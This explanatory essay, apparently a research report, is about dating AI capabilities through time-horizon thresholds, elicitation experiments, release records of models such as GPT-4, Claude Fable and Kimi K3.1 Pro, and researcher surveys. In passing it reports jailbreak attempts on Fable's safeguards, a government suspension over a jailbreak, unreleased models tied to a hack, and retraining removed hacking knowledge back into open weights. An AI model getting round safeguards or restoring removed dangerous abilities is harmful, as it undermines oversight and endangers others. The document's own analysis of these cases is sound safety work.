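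Most of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the 80% horizon was again about a tenth of that, it would be 2.7 hours, which is about 13 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. That difference is still large, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks than on neatly specified ones. Impossible requests could also explain some of it. If a fifth of the short requests in an office are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon above zero there.

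The date also depends on the kind of work. METR reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At the November rate, that is a delay of 19 to 24 months at the same threshold.

### Who sets the threshold

METR's 50% is a convenient point for measurement, and METR itself warns that it does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length. For someone deciding whether to delegate, the right threshold follows from the cost of a mistake. If a success is worth *B* and a failure costs *C*, handing the task over pays on average when

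*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *B*

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and at 99 times as much it is 99%. On the curve for Opus 4.6, each doubling of the harm relative to the benefit delays the date by about six months at the November rate, though that estimate becomes doubtful well before the threshold reaches 99%.

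A failure does less harm when someone can easily catch it. A programmer with good tests can discard bad code and ask again, so a low success rate may be enough. A shop whose agent sends refunds to the wrong customers finds out later and loses more money. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or above, especially those where errors are serious and hard to spot. It also expects failures on longer tasks to take more human effort to fix, which would raise the threshold for those tasks.

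Some organisations have tried to base a standard on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's staff reviewed evaluations that models had designed for them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These verdicts are useful to Epoch and METR, but another employer whose work is simpler or easier to check could reasonably have accepted the same models.

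A model's mistakes sometimes harm people other than its user. A company that saves money with an agent that is right 95% of the time may leave its customers to deal with the 5% it gets wrong, so the customers, or a regulator acting for them, also have a claim to set the threshold. For a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer systems, they would want a much lower threshold, because an attacker who can try 256 times without getting caught needs a success rate of only 1% to have a 92% chance of getting in.

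## Elicitation experiments: abilities present before anyone drew them out

A model may miss a threshold only because the testers used a poor method. Researchers look for such cases by using a finished model in a new way, or training it slightly further, and checking whether it can do something that ordinary use had not revealed.

The less researchers add, the stronger the case that the model already had the ability. A prompt can supply knowledge, so the most convincing experiments keep the prompt the same and change only how the software picks words from the model's predictions.

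### A different first word

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 a question with no worked examples and no request for steps. They started one answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then completed each answer greedily, taking the most likely token at each later step.

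One problem was to find the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave $60, which is wrong. The response that began with the tenth most likely token included a step-by-step calculation and ended with the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten answers, Wang and Zhou used a measure of confidence:

Δ = average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂) over the tokens of the final answer

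Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at that point. For the glasses problem, Δ was 0.994 for the worked answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. For 88 of the first 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the answer with the highest Δ contained written steps.

This method raised the largest PaLM 2 base model's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version further trained to follow instructions scored 67.8% with greedy decoding, so changing the first word recovered most of the benefit of that training. Taking the most common of ten randomly sampled answers from the base model gave only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with a direct answer.

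The method stopped working well when a solution needed three or more steps. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Worked examples in the prompt helped more on artificial puzzles like this. Wang and Zhou think the model learned a procedure from those examples and mostly copied it.

### Sampling whole answers

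Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a base model to perform like one trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Their method, power sampling, draws whole answers in proportion to *p*(*x*)^α, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *x*. They set α to 4, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the "temperature", a more familiar way to favour likely text, raises each token's probability to a power separately. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose the first word A leads to one possible answer, with a probability of 40%, and B leads to two, with 30% each. With α = 4, power sampling produces A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely single answer. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of B's two answers before applying the power, so it produces A only 16% of the time.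 In a maths problem, B might be a vague opening that could continue in many mediocre ways.

Karan and Du approximate because nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It compares the old and new versions by their probabilities under the model, correcting for how likely the rewriting process was to produce each. It always keeps the new version if this comparison favours it, and sometimes even if it doesn't. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next block, and it never checks whether the answer is right.

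On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% when sampled directly and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised its score to 78.5%. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that any user could change, was enough to reach 69.0%, which is more than three-quarters of the improvement from power sampling.

Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that gets comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. Speed matters for dating an ability because the ability can stay hidden if the method that reveals it is too slow to try widely.

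*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from power sampling with a newer base model, Qwen3-4B. Power sampling raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME competition, power sampling did no better than greedy decoding. The results are weaker partly because the starting score already came from sampling at a lowered temperature. Still, they count against the idea that better sampling can generally replace training.

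### Training a model on its own labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models without giving them any correct answers, which makes it less likely that the training taught the ability.

They wanted a base model to judge, for example, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. They gave it unlabelled solutions and searched for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

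*U* = α*P* − *I*

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true. The number α sets the balance between them. Without *I*, the search could get a high score by labelling everything true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It picks another example, gives it the label the model predicts from the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and may keep it even if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

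With Llama 3 base models, this worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for two tasks, judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. When simply asked, the base models often did no better than guessing. In another test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time and human annotators were right 60% of the time, so it could not have learned this skill by copying them.

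Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model. The model did no better than chance. A 70-billion-parameter model can almost certainly recognise the word "sun", but elicitation failed because the search had no way to discover that this was what the researchers wanted.

### Information inside the model

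In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the ability to work out what kind of help a request needs, a skill that tool use depends on. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does.

As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Choo and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to answer the three questions using the hidden states at the end of a request, before the model had written anything. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes answered all three correctly for 94% of requests. When asked to classify the same requests in words, the model got all three right for 68%.

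This is weaker evidence of an ability than a correct answer would be. A probe may find information that the model never uses, just as a photograph of a chessboard contains all the information needed to find the best move but can't play chess. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the model relied on this information when choosing tools. That would require altering the hidden states and checking whether the model's choices changed.

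The comparison also favoured the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model was given four examples in its prompt. Much of the information was available from the wording alone, since classifiers given only the text scored 83–86%. On a separate set of requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the text-only classifiers to 36–39%. The hidden states therefore contained information that the text-only classifiers missed, but 94% overstates how well the probes could extract it.

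Comparing the probabilities a model gives to different sentences is better evidence, because it requires no trained probe. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used pairs of sentences in 101 languages. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other has a single wrong word form. They tested the largest base model from each of six families. On average, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability 82% of the time, but picked it only 70% of the time when asked which was correct.

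The choice of method could move the date a capability counts as present by about two years. With an 80% threshold, Llama 3, from 2024, just passes when measured by probability, at 80.9%, but scores only 54.5% when asked. Of the six families, only Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026, pass when asked.

Both methods often gave scores near chance for languages with little text online, and Chen and Jumelet point out that this makes hidden knowledge hard to measure. Adding a short introduction in the language itself raised scores on some of these languages, so even comparing probabilities had missed some of what the models knew.

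### Learned first, shown later

Researchers who train their own small models can watch an ability develop. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on simple coloured shapes. They gave one model images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each with a matching description. They then tested whether it could draw a small blue circle, which was not in its training data.

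When asked for a small blue circle, the model at first drew something close to one of its training images, such as a large blue circle. Later in training, it began to draw small blue circles on request. Well before that, the researchers could get one by adjusting the model's internal representation directly. The model had learned to change colour and size independently before an ordinary description could make it do so.

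An ability like this has two dates within a single training run, when the model learned it and when the model showed it in response to normal input. The model may have learned it before the first date, because a better intervention might have worked sooner.

Park and colleagues suggest that large models also learn abilities suddenly and show them later, but experiments with tiny pictures of circles are weak evidence for that. Testing the idea on a commercial model would require copies saved at many points during training, which companies rarely release.

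### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or reveal it?

Reasoning models like o1 and R1 learned largely by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. If this training only reveals abilities the base model already has, that model should solve the same problems given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. With one attempt per problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of a set of difficult maths problems before reinforcement learning and 28.3% after the longest training run. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved more than the trained model, 69.1% compared with 63.9%.

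Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They conclude that training made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and caused it to lose some others.

The results are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. On MATH500, with 256 attempts per problem, several trained versions beat the base model by about a percentage point, or five problems. But all of them, including the base model, scored above 96%, which left little room for a difference. In one list of coding problems, the trained model also solved one that the base model had not.

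A high pass@k on the AIME could reflect luck. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used.

They checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 very hard questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case. The coding results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the AIME scores but does not explain the overall pattern.

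Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters after fairly short training. A project called ProRL trained for longer and reached a different conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL researchers argue that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains were on puzzles about shapes made from letters, an area where the base model was weak.

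*RL Grokking Recipe* also describes experiments with artificial puzzles designed to require strategies unlike those in the training data. After reinforcement learning in stages, a model solved every problem in one family of puzzles. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make familiar solutions more frequent. It is harder to show the same for ordinary maths, because nobody outside the company that trained a base model knows exactly which methods the model has seen.

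In an experiment from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a base model and its trained counterpart side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's choice. The base model generated the rest of the text.

The base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems in an average attempt, and the trained model alone solved 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain with only 4% of the tokens coming from the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

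The other borrowed words were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its score to 4.5%. The placement of the checks seems to matter, and a simple rule could not reproduce it. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

The base model wrote 96% of the successful text, but this does not establish that training reveals reasoning the model already had. The average answer was about 6,200 tokens long, so the other 4% is roughly 250 choices that the base model did not make. Those choices could matter as much as a grandmaster's advice to a novice on the critical moves of a chess game, and a novice who wins with that help has not shown a grandmaster's ability.

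With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even on problems it rarely solved itself. Zhang and colleagues do not take this as proof that training created new reasoning, and note that a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can write.

In small open models with ordinary amounts of training, reinforcement learning appears mostly to make existing reasoning more reliable. ProRL and the artificial puzzles suggest that it is not always limited to this. Whether o1's training created its long reasoning is still unknown, because outsiders can't run the same comparison on its base model.

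If training only makes solutions more frequent, the date of first demonstration belongs to the base model and the reliability date to the trained one. If training creates the ability, both dates belong to the trained model.

### How much training an enhancement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared prompts, tools and light training on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, they estimate the amount *C*′ needed to train a model to the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

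Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although OpenAI had used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-3. Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. On many benchmarks, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase.

If developers increased training computation fourfold each year, a ninefold increase would take about 19 months. A good prompt discovered today could therefore give an existing model a score that models without the prompt would not reach for another year and a half.

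The estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other papers, and many of their figures are only lower bounds. The gains are narrow, too: training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. The measure also does not separate elicitation from other kinds of help, such as giving a model a calculator, which adds something the model did not have before.

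Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many people who could never afford to train such a model could therefore afford to look for abilities in one. The researchers suggest a safety buffer for this reason, with developers introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

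### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

The worry that a prompt could do the task for the model also applies to training. We can make this worry concrete by comparing what prompting and training each add.

| Method | What the researchers supply | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Different first word (Wang and Zhou) | No examples or answers | Ten answers instead of one |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | No examples or answers | About nine times as many tokens per answer |
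| Chain-of-thought prompting (as estimated by Davidson and colleagues) | One sentence or a few worked examples | About ten times the cost of running the model |
| Self-generated labels (Wen and colleagues) | Unlabelled examples, a task description and a rule against contradictions | A search for labels, then fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning (Yue and colleagues) | 2,000 maths problems with checkable answers | About 460,000 attempts in the longest run, plus the training itself |
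| Tool training (Toolformer, as estimated by Davidson and colleagues) | Five tools, with examples of how to call them | About 0.1% of the original training |
| Learning from a stronger model (as estimated by Davidson and colleagues) | Detailed explanations written by that model | About 2.5% of the original training |

The amount of computation used does not by itself show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. A few pages of worked solutions take little computation to process and can contain a whole method. Reinforcement learning takes far more, but each attempt is only marked right or wrong. Over 460,000 attempts, those marks come to at most 58 kilobytes of information, about as much as a long essay, and include no explanation of how to solve a problem.

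A better test is whether the added material contains the ability. By this test, learning from a stronger model is teaching, and Yue and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's written solutions scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect a new ability when training adds one, which gives more weight to their finding of so little sign of one after reinforcement learning.

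However, training can create an ability that the added material does not contain. Yue and colleagues mention programs that learned to play Go at a superhuman level from scratch, through reinforcement learning. Such a program only needs to be told who won. Given enough attempts, a language model could in principle discover new methods just from being told whether its answers are right or wrong. The lack of a method in that feedback therefore does not prove that the model already had one.

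In unclear cases, researchers can apply the same prompt or light training to a weaker model as a control. If it works only on the stronger model, that model must have contributed part of the ability, though the prompt or training may have supplied the rest. In Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiments, for example, worked examples helped large models a great deal and small ones hardly at all.

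### Why the evidence sets only a latest date

Sampling from a model differently doesn't change its parameters, so any ability this draws out was there when training finished. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B in September 2024. With a 70% threshold on MATH500, the model failed under both standard sampling methods that Karan and Du tried, but passed with power sampling, the method they published in October 2025. Unless it had memorised the problems, it therefore had the ability to pass by September 2024, 13 months earlier.

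Failure does not show that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 1,024 independent attempts at a problem, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3% under those conditions, but the rate could be higher with a different prompt. Even with the same prompt, more attempts can produce a success. In Zhang and colleagues' larger test, the base model solved 31% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts and 62% within 256. A tester who stopped at 16 would have wrongly listed about 37 problems as beyond the model.

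Elicitation experiments can therefore show that an ability was present by a certain date, but not that it was absent before then. Repeated failure with many good methods makes absence more likely, especially if the same methods work on other models. How much more likely depends on how hard people tried, so the record of a failed test should include the methods and the number of attempts.

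## Release records: internal use, restricted access and public availability

Outsiders can run elicitation experiments only on models they can access, and a company may use a model for months before it lets anyone else try it. One model can therefore have up to five access dates: when the developer finishes training it, when staff start using it, when selected outsiders get it, when the company sells it to the public, and when anyone can download its parameters. Many models are never released for download, and some are never made available outside the company.

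### From training to public release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card, a safety document published with the model. It also began recruiting outside experts that month to look for faults in the model. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to people on a waitlist, and five weeks later it revealed that they had been using GPT-4. OpenAI released the model under its own name to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended.

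The delay in releasing GPT-4 made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The public got ChatGPT and GPT-4 within three and a half months of each other, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at least five months apart.

Even the end of training isn't a single moment, because developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, along the way, and staff can use an early one while training continues. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies use a new checkpoint only for safety tests until a set number of days after they file its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, with an auditor. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. The aim is safety,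 but the filings would also prove that a particular model existed on a particular day, which outsiders currently have to take on trust.

Safety policies have mostly focused on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash-testing cars, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a model can also do harm while only staff have access to it. Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

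### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Most of Anthropic's employees could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, according to a METR chart that Brinton reproduces in *If it's not safe for the public*. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly so they could find security flaws in important software. It did not put the model on general sale.

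Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together and made Fable 5 available to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to get round Fable's safeguards. Some outsiders therefore had access to the model weeks before customers did.

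On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this happened three days after the launch, which puts the launch on 9 June. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some staff lost access as well as the public.

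The models remained as capable as before. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known security flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that account is right, the order removed one model with this ability and left others on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, and the government's letter gave no details.

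The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. As with ChatGPT's browsing feature in 2023, the launch date alone isn't enough, because someone studying Fable's effects in the second half of June needs to know that customers had lost access to it.

| Stage | GPT-4 | Claude Mythos and Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | August 2022 | An early version of Mythos Preview existed by late February 2026. |
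| Used by staff | Between August 2022 and March 2023 | Late February 2026 for most employees |
| Open to selected outsiders | From August 2022 for testers, and February 2023 for people on Bing's waitlist | April 2026 for Mythos Preview |
| Sold to the public | 14 March 2023 | 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 |
| Withdrawn | No suspension at launch | 12 June 2026, temporarily |

Anthropic could switch Fable off because customers used it on computers that Anthropic controlled. A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up that option, because people who have downloaded the model will still have it even if the company closes its own service. China's Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its parameters public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

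### Released versions with less ability

A public model may lack an ability that its developer has already demonstrated. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the two models, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, have the same core capabilities. But Fable blocks most questions about biology research and many about cybersecurity, and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to trusted researchers.

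In one test, Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled the protective shells of 28 of 34 harmless viruses of a kind that some therapies use to deliver drugs. A biologist who gave Fable the same problem would probably get an answer from Opus instead, because a filter makes the ability unavailable in the product even though the model still has it.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The hacking ability still reached the public in October 2026 if the threshold is 80%, but not if it is 85%.

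Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and, with the right material, try to train the missing knowledge back in. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that this would cost little compared with the original training. If someone succeeds, the 85% version will become available without an announcement from Moonshot, and a historian who relies on company releases will miss it.

Release dates also don't show how well an ability worked or whether people used it. Anthropic's first version of computer use was error-prone, and OpenAI's free users mostly ignored the reasoning model. A historian needs test results and usage figures to learn this, and companies choose which usage figures to publish.

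### How far ahead the staff are

To compare internal and public models, one needs a common scale. Epoch AI has one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all three together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

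Adding harder benchmarks extends the scale, and *over eight months of progress in two* notes that the index doesn't reach a ceiling as many single benchmarks do. Anthropic calculates its own version from public and internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Fable 5.2, for instance, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 173 on Epoch's.

The chart that Brinton reproduces comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and reviewed its internal data. They plotted each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. A small research team may have had the model earlier, so the chart probably understates the lead of the insiders with the earliest access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and several models appear only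 under labels such as "Model 4".

Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one for every day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 points if Fable isn't counted as public while it was switched off.

Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, uses a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate:

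5 points ÷ 29 points per year × 12 ≈ 2.1 months

The larger gap of 5.4 points comes to 2.2 months, but the rate used to convert points to months is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, that interval implies an average gap of about 1.4 to 2.6 months.

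The average can also be a poor guide to how long the public waited for a particular model. About three and a half months passed between the day most staff could use an early Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. At other times staff were hardly ahead. dprkay points to two internal models that were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, or about three weeks of progress.

Anthropic published more recent figures in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's index scores over time and a measure of how well its models predict text after pre-training. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

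Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares an internal model's score of 186.3 with Fable 5.2's 179.4. At 29 points a year, the 6.9-point gap is just under three months of progress. A commenter who assumed 24 points a year got about three and a half months. The same commenter put the internal November model 4.5 points above the September one, so the September model would have scored about 181.8. If so, Fable 5.2, which the public got in November, was weaker than a model Anthropic had two months earlier.

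The 5-point gap is an average over seven months, while the 6.9-point gap is from soon after a new internal model appeared, when one would expect the gap to be large, so these figures don't show that the gap grew. There is also measurement error. The commenter notes that Anthropic's documentation gives Mythos 5.2 177.1 points, 2.3 fewer than Fable 5.2 has in Kaplan's charts, although the two models have the same core capabilities. Anthropic may have changed how it weights the benchmarks. A discrepancy of that size equals about a month of progress.

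### First demonstrations by unreleased models

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that the mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, so this ability was first demonstrated with a model that the public could not use.

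When a company demonstrates a model that nobody else can run, outsiders usually have to trust its account. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from it how many attempts the model needed, how much the mathematician contributed, or whether Fable 5.2 could have produced it with the same help. The last question affects how the capability is dated, because if Fable 5.2 could have produced the proof, the ability was already latent in a public model, and the internal model was only the first that somebody used in the right way.

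A partial comparison is possible for another famous theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had produced a computer-checkable proof of it in 11 days. By Anthropic's account, which Deutscher repeats, Fable 5.2 later produced one in 30 hours. About two months separate the announcement from Fable 5.2's release, close to the average gap on the index.

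The speed is poor evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model, because it ran 1,000 agents at once, while the first project used dozens, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's staff also already knew the job was possible and had seen how one attempt succeeded. A customer who bought access to Fable 5.2 on release day would have had the model, but not necessarily the software, money or experience to repeat the result.

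### Whether the gap will widen

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the public to fall further behind AI companies, partly because a fixed delay creates a larger gap when progress is faster. At the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, a company that released every model 90 days after its staff got it would be just under 4 points ahead of the public. At 29 points a year, the same delay would put it just over 7 points ahead.

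Patel's second reason is that the delay will grow. Before releasing a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. That work takes effort away from developing the next model. Patel also thinks companies may fear a political reaction if every release threatens more jobs. And he expects the leading company to believe it will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

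The first reason is arithmetic, and it holds as long as progress keeps speeding up. The second is a forecast about what companies will want, but they also have strong reasons to release models. Sales help pay for the computers that train the next model, and customers may leave for a rival with a better product. Anthropic sold three versions of Fable in the five months to November, even though the government had made it switch off the first.

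Competition only partly limits the gap between a company's internal and public models. To keep its customers, a company needs to sell something about as good as its rivals' public models, which may be much weaker than its own best. If one company gets far ahead, it can hold back its strongest model and still have the best product on the market. If all the leading companies hold back their strongest models, none loses customers to the others by doing so.

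Mills reports that some staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models for internal use. The idea is under debate because many employees doubt that the companies can release the models safely. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

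Patel proposes forbidding companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton would let them use only publicly released models for internal research. Under either rule, a model would have to be publicly available before it was used in AI research, the reverse of what happened with Mythos. Mills describes another possibility, in which companies keep their best models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics or business. A customer might then receive a new drug design or a proof from a model that was never publicly released.

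## Surveys, forecasts and company thresholds: dating by judgement

We can use test results and release records to date an ability that a system has already shown. If the ability hasn't arrived yet, or the tests are too easy to measure it, the date has to come from the judgement of someone such as a researcher answering a survey, a forecaster, or an AI company deciding whether its own model has become dangerous.

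### Two definitions, seventy years apart

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outdo people at all work, using two versions of the question. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

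The combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the same chance of full automation by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Under these definitions, full automation of jobs can't come later than machines that can do every task. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual had to give contradictory answers, but that doesn't explain why the two groups' forecasts were about 70 years apart.

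The questions that came before may explain some of the gap. Before answering the occupation version, researchers had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. Someone who has just tried to picture a robot surgeon may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do every job. The gap had already appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away and high-level machine intelligence 45 years away.

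The answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey came before o1 and most of the tool use that people now take for granted, so it is better evidence about how question wording affects answers than about when machines will do all work.

Both versions told researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A respondent should therefore date an ability from when somebody could build a machine that has it, which may be earlier than any first demonstration. A journalist who reports 2047 as the year machines will take everyone's job has mistaken a feasibility date for an adoption date, which would come much later.

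### Writing the rules in advance

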